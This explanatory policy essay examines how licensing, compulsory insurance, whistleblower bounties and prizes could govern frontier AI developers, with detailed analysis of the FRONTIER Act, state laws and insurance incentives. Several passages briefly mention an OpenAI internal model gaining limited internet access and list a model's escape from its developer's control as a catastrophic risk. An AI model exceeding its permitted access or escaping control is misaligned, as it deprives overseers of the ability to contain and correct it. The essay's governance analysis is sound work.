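# Combining licensing, insurance, whistleblower bounties and prizes to govern advanced AI

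## The four instruments and the incentive problem each addresses

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In most places, it decides for itself how much to spend on testing and security before it trains or releases a model, and people outside the company may suffer much of the harm if it decides badly. Four policy instruments are meant to influence that decision. A licence is permission that a company needs from a public authority to start or continue an activity, and the authority can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Compulsory insurance requires a developer to hold a policy that pays for harm the developer does to others. A whistleblower bounty is a cash reward, usually a share of the penalty, for a person whose information leads to enforcement. A prize is money that a funder pays after somebody achieves a stated result, whereas a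 grant is paid before the work.

As of December 2026, no country has all four instruments. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's survey *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The combination also has no canonical text. Its parts come from separate literatures on accident economics, insurance, whistleblower law and innovation policy, and people who write about one part often say little about the others.

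### What a developer will do unprompted

Plenty of safety work pays for itself. If buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, they pay more for the safe one, and a company that sells an unsafe one loses its reputation and gets sued. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from this standard result, which applies to some AI failures. For example, language models invent facts, and customers who notice keep the models away from high-stakes work until the problem shrinks, so whichever developer fixes it gains a large advantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses this case to argue that competition should produce a good deal of care against frequent accidents that harm customers.

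Rare catastrophes are different. Work that makes one less likely wins few sales, because no customer sees the accident that failed to happen. A developer can understand such a risk perfectly well and still, comparing its own costs with its own benefits, do less than it should. Economists set the standard at the point where one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of harm, counting harm to everybody. Four separate things pull a developer below that point. (All of this treats companies as if they cared only for profit. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote, find that implausible and use it as a worst case.)

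### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who didn't decide on it. The brake part that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Harm from AI can spread much further beyond the customer.

The law usually deals with this through liability, a duty to pay for harm one has caused. The victim must ordinarily show that the defendant was careless, unless strict liability applies. Liability shifts an outsider's loss to the developer if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay, but either condition can fail. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources, a harm too diffuse to attribute to a single firm, and note that future generations cannot sue.

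A firm's inability to pay for the harm it causes is the easier failure to address. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an illustration from the policy analyst Dean Ball in which somebody uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, while Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company's owners would not bear most of that loss, whatever a court decided. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause and so has too little reason to prevent it.

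A smaller example, with invented numbers, is a developer worth $20 billion whose work could lead to an accident that costs $200 billion. The chance of the accident in any one year is 0.1%, and a precaution that costs $60 million for the year would halve that chance.

Insurance addresses this problem by putting a price on the risk before anything goes wrong. The developer pays an annual premium, which rises when it grows careless and falls when it takes precautions, provided the insurer judges the risk well. A reader commenting on *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), a catalogue of governance practices, likens accurately priced premiums to a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Accurate pricing may be hard to achieve, and Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that an insurance market could work until somebody finds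 a way to price risks with so little history.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that developers' inability to pay damages causes less of the problem than people think, a conclusion he says surprised him. A sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt many of the start-ups, though the largest listed technology companies would survive it. But he suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently even if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash against an accident.

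That is an intuition about two people, and it depends on the size of the accident. If the harm were $200 billion, or Ball's $5 trillion, far more companies would be unable to pay. Company values also change. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in early 2025 by Trout's figures, and $800 billion in Ball's illustration of 2026. So a developer may be judgment-proof for an accident one year and able to pay for the same accident the next. None of this undermines Trout's main point that a developer able to pay every claim would have other reasons to hurry.

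### A race that penalises whoever waits

Suppose several developers are building similar systems and each badly wants to finish first. If one moves money from safety testing to speed, its rivals become less likely to win, so they cut their own testing to catch up. Once all of them have done this, their relative positions are about the same as before, but every one of them is building something more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because each company would prefer that nobody cut testing, but none can bring that about alone.

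The argument depends on there being a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and often does better as a result. But the people who run and fund these companies behave as if there were. When Trout wrote, investors valued OpenAI at roughly 75 times its last annual revenue, and the heads of the leading developers described the technology in terms of humanity's survival. He adds that for a start-up that loses money every month, falling behind feels like a much more real danger than a lawsuit over an accident that will probably never happen.

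Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies the collective action problem as the main justification. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

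These are interested parties, and a company that wants to keep going can use the argument to justify doing so. Anthropic's policy also says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so this is a forecast rather than evidence from a company that waited and lost. Lorica recounts a small counterexample, in which OpenAI paused some of its training after an internal model gained limited access to the internet in September 2026. But a pause to repair one's own defences probably sets a company back much less in the race than an open-ended wait for safety research to catch up.

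Licensing addresses the race between developers directly, because a developer loses nothing by waiting if its rivals must wait too. It sets the same minimum standard for every competitor before the activity starts. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes licensing a whole organisation, as governments do with banks, and approving one large training run at a time, as they do with clinical trials. Other industries give some reason to think a minimum standard can hold. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have jointly raised the minimum. However, a licensing requirement applies only within its jurisdiction. AI companies can relocate, and governments may loosen their rules to attract them.

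A licence also guards against mistakes by well-meaning developers. If several developers want only to benefit humanity, but each has imperfect knowledge and is free to release a powerful system, then the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly conclude its system is safe. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Refusing a licence stops a founder who sincerely believes there is no risk, whereas an insurance premium does little to stop that founder if they can afford to pay.

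### What insiders know and regulators do not

Both the licensing authority and the insurer need to know how dangerous a system is, but the developer knows more than either. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, this gap means that a rule may be out of date by the time officials understand a system well enough to write it. For example, a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size will miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous. Regulators who cannot measure a risk may also be far too strict about it, which also does harm.

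This gap has two causes. Sometimes nobody knows how a model will fail, because neural networks are hard to interpret and even the people who train them struggle to predict their failures. At other times somebody inside the company knows but has reasons to keep quiet, and a whistleblower bounty can help only in these cases.

Those reasons can be strong. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, when the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection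 Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes both episodes.

Anti-retaliation protection, a legal ban on punishing someone for reporting, at best leaves an employee no worse off. American states and the federal government have had such protections for decades, "with strongly varying degrees of effectiveness" (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). A bounty goes further and pays the employee for the risk. It takes effect once a violation has begun, ideally before anyone is hurt. It may also deter violations, since an executive thinking of hiding a test result has to consider that any colleague who has seen it might report it.

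But a bounty that pays a share of the penalty is worth nothing if the reported conduct carries no penalty. The complaint in the open letter therefore applies fully to bounties, because the dangerous conduct must first be made unlawful. Licence conditions are one way to do that.

### Knowledge that rivals get for nothing

In 1956 Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra and gained no competitive edge from them. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let its competitors use the design. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) credits Volvo with foresight, because the company benefited greatly from its reputation for safety, but also explains why one should not count on that happening again. A developer that publishes a safety breakthrough bears the whole cost of finding it, and its competitors then use it freely. Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. It encourages companies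 to keep such discoveries secret or not to look for them, and both are bad for the public.

Some safety research escapes the problem because it also makes a better product. For example, developers have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and they continue to pay for it. Trout contrasts this with exploratory research, such as work on systems with mathematically verifiable guarantees. The costs of that research come early, it may never succeed, and any result would be an idea, which spreads more easily than a machine. In one survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be prioritized more, which is consistent with a shortage.

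Lack of money does not explain why AI companies underinvest in safety. By Arbel's account, OpenAI promised its long-term safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave the team 1% or 2%. Companies' decisions about where to assign their next team of engineers have to change.

A prize changes that by paying for the result itself, and the funder can require publication, so the winner loses nothing by sharing. Arbel favors tax credits, preference in government purchasing, and medals, and does not propose cash prizes. He acknowledges that real safety research is hard to tell from general work on making models more capable, which weakens the tax credit because companies label their own work. A prize avoids this problem by paying only when the result is delivered, but someone must define that result in advance. That could be hard, since AI, as Arbel himself remarks,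 does not yet have its three-point seat belt.

### Where the matching is loose

Insurance can serve some of the same purposes as licensing and prizes. An insurer that may have to pay for a catastrophe wants to prevent it, so it can inspect the developer, demand particular safeguards and refuse cover to a company that will not adopt them, much as a licensing body would. It can also fund research, as a prize fund does. A post published by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a homeowner who fireproofs a house. This also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner gets nothing for that, whereas an insurer that covers most of the street collects much of the benefit. Similarly, a single insurer for all the main AI developers would have reason to pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone, though Trout does not expect it to pay for speculative new kinds of AI that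 its customers do not sell.

Licensing and insurance overlap in American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the plant owners set up a body to inspect one another, and they later tied it to an insurer that they own jointly. A plant must belong to the inspection body to buy cover from the insurer, and the inspections affect its premium. A federal regulator can also take away a plant's licence. However, the operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The LawAI post quotes Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risk in a way that leads companies to reduce it.

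Several proposals already combine two of the instruments, or one of them with something similar. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system in which developers need government approval, and it recommends rewards as well as protection for employees who report violations. Ball (2025) would let government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This is a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for a firm that meets a stated standard.

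Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a pilot in which the state approves up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately. Their certificates help a developer in court but do not shield it completely. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its own assessor, and proposes compulsory insurance to fix this. The campaign site Extinction Bounties would instead link insurance to informants. The offender's fine would go to whoever proves the offence, and an insurer would guarantee the fine.

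## Designing the licence

In 2023 OpenAI argued that governments should license powerful AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the federal government later actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. By December 2026 licensing had returned in a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. But people mean quite different things by licensing, and much of the disagreement is about details: what needs permission, how large a model or company must be before the duty applies, what evidence the applicant provides, who judges it, and how the permission ends.

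### What needs permission

The broadest option is a licence for the company. An authority examines its security, management and testing procedures, and the company may then build and release models without seeking approval for each one. This suits a product that changes every few weeks. But the authority does not review each model, and a well-run company can still train one that nobody should release.

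If each training run needs a licence, the regulator decides before a potentially dangerous model exists. This matters because a thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) even if the company never sells access to it. But nobody can test a model before training it, so the applicant can offer only a forecast of its abilities and a plan for guarding it.

Most people imagine a licence for release, which gives the authority a finished product to test. If the developer plans to publish the weights, release is also the last useful moment for a check, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. However, developers use new models internally before releasing them. The OpenAI model that gained limited internet access in September 2026 was internal, so a licence for release would not have covered it. A regulator worried about AI that speeds up AI research should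 probably care most about internal use.

Finally, a government can license the inspectors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have the Department of Commerce license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and would require the largest developers to hire one. The developers themselves would need no licence. The government would not have to judge every model, but a developer could release a model its verifier thought unsafe, unless some other power stopped it.

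### Where the duty starts

Most proposals measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows this number before training starts, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested 10²⁶ operations as one possible threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure, as do California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

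Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and the law would no longer cover a model of that capability.

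The FRONTIER Act handles this badly. It would have an Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise admires the bill, wants the threshold to be adjustable in both directions. He would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated tests of dangerous abilities. The European Commission can already amend its threshold and designate models that fall below it.

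Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, so a licence for training runs has to rely on compute or something else that an official can measure in advance. A licence for release can use test scores.

Thresholds are also relevant to the worry that licensing helps incumbents. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue, and they tend to help write the standards. OpenAI's call for licences in 2023 did not reassure people who held this view. The usual response is to exempt smaller companies by revenue or spending, and the FRONTIER Act would place the heaviest duties on the incumbents. This answers most of the objection, but it gives growing companies a reason to stay below the threshold. It also assumes that small companies cannot build dangerous models, which becomes less true as training gets cheaper.

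### Evidence, and who can judge it

An applicant could show that it follows a published standard, submit test results, or write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Compliance with a standard is the easiest to check, but standards go out of date the fastest. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who don't find one may not have tried hard enough. The developer has to state its assumptions in a safety case, and someone else must be able to find any flaws in them.

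Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them work for the developers or could. A government agency that pays civil-service salaries may therefore approve models it does not understand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity.

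Much depends on what happens if the authority does not decide by the deadline. If models are then approved automatically, an understaffed authority will let some through without proper review. If they stay prohibited until approved, as new medicines do, the same authority will delay all of them, including models that would have done a lot of good, which gives companies strong reasons to lobby for its budget. For a technology with rare but enormous accidents, delay seems the less harmful mistake, although that depends on how long the queue gets.

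The main solution proposed for the shortage of expertise is to license private verifiers, which can pay more than a government does and can compete with one another. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In these markets, the government sets the goal and private regulators compete to find the best way to reach it. King expects former AI company engineers and insurance veterans to set up such firms, and developers to avoid verifiers known for being slow or incompetent.

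Developers might also avoid a verifier known for being strict, so it matters a great deal who pays the verifier. The scheme still requires expertise in government, since an official who cannot judge a model may have trouble judging a method for judging models. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on issuing and withdrawing IVO licences. King adds that Congress should invest heavily in CAISI, for which an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year.

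### Expiry, suspension and the minimum

When a licence expires, the holder must show again that it meets the requirements, whereas under a permanent licence the regulator must prove that something has gone wrong. Expiry is therefore more useful when the risk is changing fast. Because a year is a long time for a frontier model, continuous monitoring with a duty to report changes would suit it better than annual renewal, although monitoring costs more and needs inspectors with standing access.

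Suspension is easy to carry out when customers reach a model through the developer's own servers, but nearly useless once copies of the weights are in circulation. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks rely on also causes harm, so an official who has only that power will hesitate to use it. Narrower measures, such as disabling one feature or cutting off one group of users, are more credible threats.

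Even a well-enforced licence gives a developer no reason to spend more on safety than the minimum standard requires. Regulators can raise that standard at each renewal, basing it on the best current practice rather than a fixed list. But a developer that knows this may keep quiet about a better safeguard for fear of having to adopt it everywhere. These weak incentives are the strongest reason to pair a licence with something that rewards developers for exceeding the minimum, such as lower insurance premiums.

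### Three earlier designs

Anderljung and his 23 co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, treated licensing as the strongest of several ways to enforce safety standards. The weaker options were voluntary certification and a supervisor who can punish violations afterwards. A licence to release a model would work much like a licence to sell a medicine. The developer would have to show that it had met the standards, and would keep the licence only while it continued to meet them.

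They thought this might not be enough, because somebody can steal or leak a model before release, companies already use models internally, and some models may never be meant for sale. So they suggested a second licence for development, which could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They also proposed subsidies to help smaller companies comply. They wrote that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger, and that licensing would be justified only for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm that other rules could not control. AI systems have since become far more capable, so the argument that it is too early for licensing is now much weaker.

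*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with medicines more closely. It uses the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes a government licence depend on the results. The main attraction of this system is that it produces evidence. A drug company runs expensive trials because it cannot sell the drug without them, and a frontier developer would have the same reason to find out what its model can do.

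But they list four ways in which the fit is poor. First, regulators would struggle to define the product. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after approval, and each change may alter the risk. The harms also involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty: nobody can put a sensible probability on them. A clinical trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but no trial of a few thousand users would reveal the rate of an event that happens once and kills thousands.

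The risks can also spread from one person or system to another, so a trial on consenting users does not contain them. It is also hard to say who should apply for approval when one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to customers. Carpenter and Ezell think that experience with lighter rules, and better methods of testing, could solve some of these problems. That suggests starting with disclosure and outside testing and adding approval later, though this helps only if dangerous models don't arrive before the approval requirement is in place.

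ControlAI, a campaign group, is much more pessimistic about the risk. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and proposes licences at three points in the supply chain. Operators of large data centres would need a compute licence and would have to know who their customers are. Developers would need a training licence before starting to train a model above a set size. Anyone who wanted to substantially extend a licensed model's abilities for a new use would need an application licence, which could be granted faster because the underlying model would already have approval.

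The plan answers two of Carpenter and Ezell's points. The application licence deals with models that change after approval, and separate licences for separate actors deal with the number of parties involved. The compute licence also helps officials notice a developer that never applied. The plan does not solve the measurement problem and instead adds bans, for example on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Readers who think superintelligence is unlikely or manageable will find the plan excessive. For those who share ControlAI's premise, the lighter 2023 design leaves too much to the judgement of whoever issues the licence.

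### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, that draft contained a system of outside verifiers for CAISI to run. The new bill moves that job to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sorts developers into three tiers.

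| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun or finished training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register |
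| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The lowest tier has no revenue test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft had one, at $50 million, so the July bill covers some small companies that the draft would not have. In the upper tiers a company must meet both money tests, and King objects that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything. The gap is wider than he suggests, because a company with no revenue would not even count as large and so would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor.

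One clause of the bill in effect creates a register of large developers, useful mainly for knowing whom to contact. It resembles a licence because a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every year. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for breaking the rule is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion.

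The real licence goes to the verifier. To get one, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring risk and keeping its methods current. Once hired, the verifier can see the developer's unredacted records and systems, and its review covers internal use as well as release. It sends each report to the developer and the government at the same time, which makes it hard for the developer to soften the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will address the findings, and within another week the verifier states whether that is enough.

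An IVO must lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That gives verifiers a reason to report faults, and perhaps to protect themselves by making many minor recommendations. They face little other risk, because the bill makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a seriously injured victim, or the representative of someone killed or seriously injured, can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

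#### Benefits against risks

The verifier judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, weighing both by probability and size. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

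This test is looser than the economists' standard of precaution, though it sounds similar. Take a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is plainly worth buying, but the test does not require it because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The test also permits more danger when a model looks more useful. The definition does not specify whose benefits count, or how a verifier should estimate them before anyone has used the model.

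The objection about minimum standards still holds, because a developer with a very profitable model could pass the test with quite modest safeguards. A regulator might fairly reply that any stricter test would demand a precision nobody has, and the Under Secretary could add minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation.

#### What happens after a bad report

The bill punishes a developer for refusing access, hiding the IVO's report or lying about its response, at up to $1 million per violation per day, but it has no equivalent penalty if the IVO reports that a model fails the test. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could fill this gap, depending on how broadly a court reads the phrase. The developer must also obey its own published framework, so if it has promised there not to release a model that fails, releasing one would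 break the law.

The $1 million fine is small, though its size matters less than its target. It would hurt a company that only just qualifies as very large, which takes in about $4.6 million a day. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, it is less than 1% of a day's revenue.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as mainly a visibility bill, but one that also includes a strong enforcement tool, the power to issue emergency orders.

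### Forty-five days, then ninety

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power applies to all three tiers. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act without a referral.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of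 times, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.

Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. Orders also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so developers can't use these to evade an order. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

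Under a true licence, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough before anyone uses it, whereas here the Secretary has to show that it is dangerous, possibly when millions of people already rely on it. The word "imminent" may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition covers a model that poses such a chance today, even if the disaster is years away. A court might well insist on a reading closer to the ordinary meaning.

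The same section makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans, but a Secretary who is slow or friendly to the industry could leave the rest of the government unable to act on that ground.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was pushing for a committee session in September and for new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,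 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The Senate did no better. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled two weeks later.

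After the Democrats won Congress, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) discuss it alongside two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

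Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill that would create a full licence, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long at the current pace.

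None of these has become law. The July bill expires when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, and the new majority will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The July figures may change in the revised version. The bill's most interesting feature, a licence for the verifier, is also in MONITOR, so a developer might eventually face both an outside verifier and an official who can refuse.

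### From disclosure to permission

California's SB 53 requires disclosure but gives no official the power to delay a release. Since January 2026, a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new one. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its commitments, though the developer writes those commitments itself.

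New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, and the law now resembles California's, with a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names all three as the kind of law that the bill would override.

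That override covered transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and left the states free to regulate how people use AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor from California, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". But under such an override, a weak federal rule would also be the strictest one available, which probably explains why the December bills dropped the idea.

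The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring permission, though a developer can still put a model on the European market without asking first. A company whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any systemic risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, about four times the total of a year of $1 million daily penalties under the FRONTIER Act.

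The July FRONTIER Act is hard to rank against European law. Its verifiers would inspect the largest companies every six months, which European law does not require, but it could stop a model only in an emergency. Only MONITOR, and SAFE with its binding standards, would require a decision on a model before its release.

### Assessors inside the companies

Meanwhile, developers have agreed to give some outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to what they publish but cannot veto publication. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research,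 Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI may remove confidential material and ask for delays.

These arrangements help with the shortage of expertise by training people outside the companies to do what an IVO would do. METR has already used its access to criticise Anthropic's account of its risks. But unlike bank examiners, who work for an authority that can close a bank, these assessors work under agreements that the developer helped to write. Their findings stop nothing unless the developer acts on them, by choice or under public pressure.

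Government pressure is growing too. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also note that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards that keep people in control as superintelligence approaches. A developer that already pays for outside assessment has a commercial reason to want its rivals held to the same duty. Its support for such a duty is still worth having, but should be judged by whether it also accepts an assessor it did not choose and a decision it cannot overrule.

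## Requiring insurance for catastrophic harm

The $20 billion developer discussed earlier could spend $60 million to halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $200 billion accident. The precaution is well worth buying because it removes $100 million of expected harm a year (0.05% of $200 billion). But the developer's owners can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution is worth just $10 million to them (0.05% of $20 billion), and they decline to buy it. The economist Steven Shavell formalized this judgment-proof problem in 1986. It is the standard argument for compulsory insurance, because a company has no reason to buy cover against claims it could never pay.

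Suppose the law requires this developer to hold $150 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then $150 million a year without the precaution and $75 million with it, so the developer spends $60 million to save $75 million. The developer still couldn't pay for the accident, but its annual premium now reflects most of the risk.

This works only if the premium depends on what the developer does. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge them all the same premium, so taking the precaution doesn't lower it. For smaller accidents, a flat premium is worse than no insurance. Suppose the precaution also halves a 0.1% chance of a $15 billion accident, which the developer could pay for. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the developer's expected loss by another $7.5 million. With flat-rate cover, the insurer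 bears that loss, so the developer no longer has this incentive to take the precaution, a problem known as moral hazard.

What the precaution saves the owners each year, for the $200 billion accident alone, depends on the insurance they hold:

| Insurance | Saved on premium | Saved on own assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10 million | $10 million |
| $150 billion, flat premium | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
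| $150 billion, risk-priced | $75 million | $10 million | $85 million |
| $20 billion, risk-priced | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion, risk-priced | $1 million | $10 million | $11 million |

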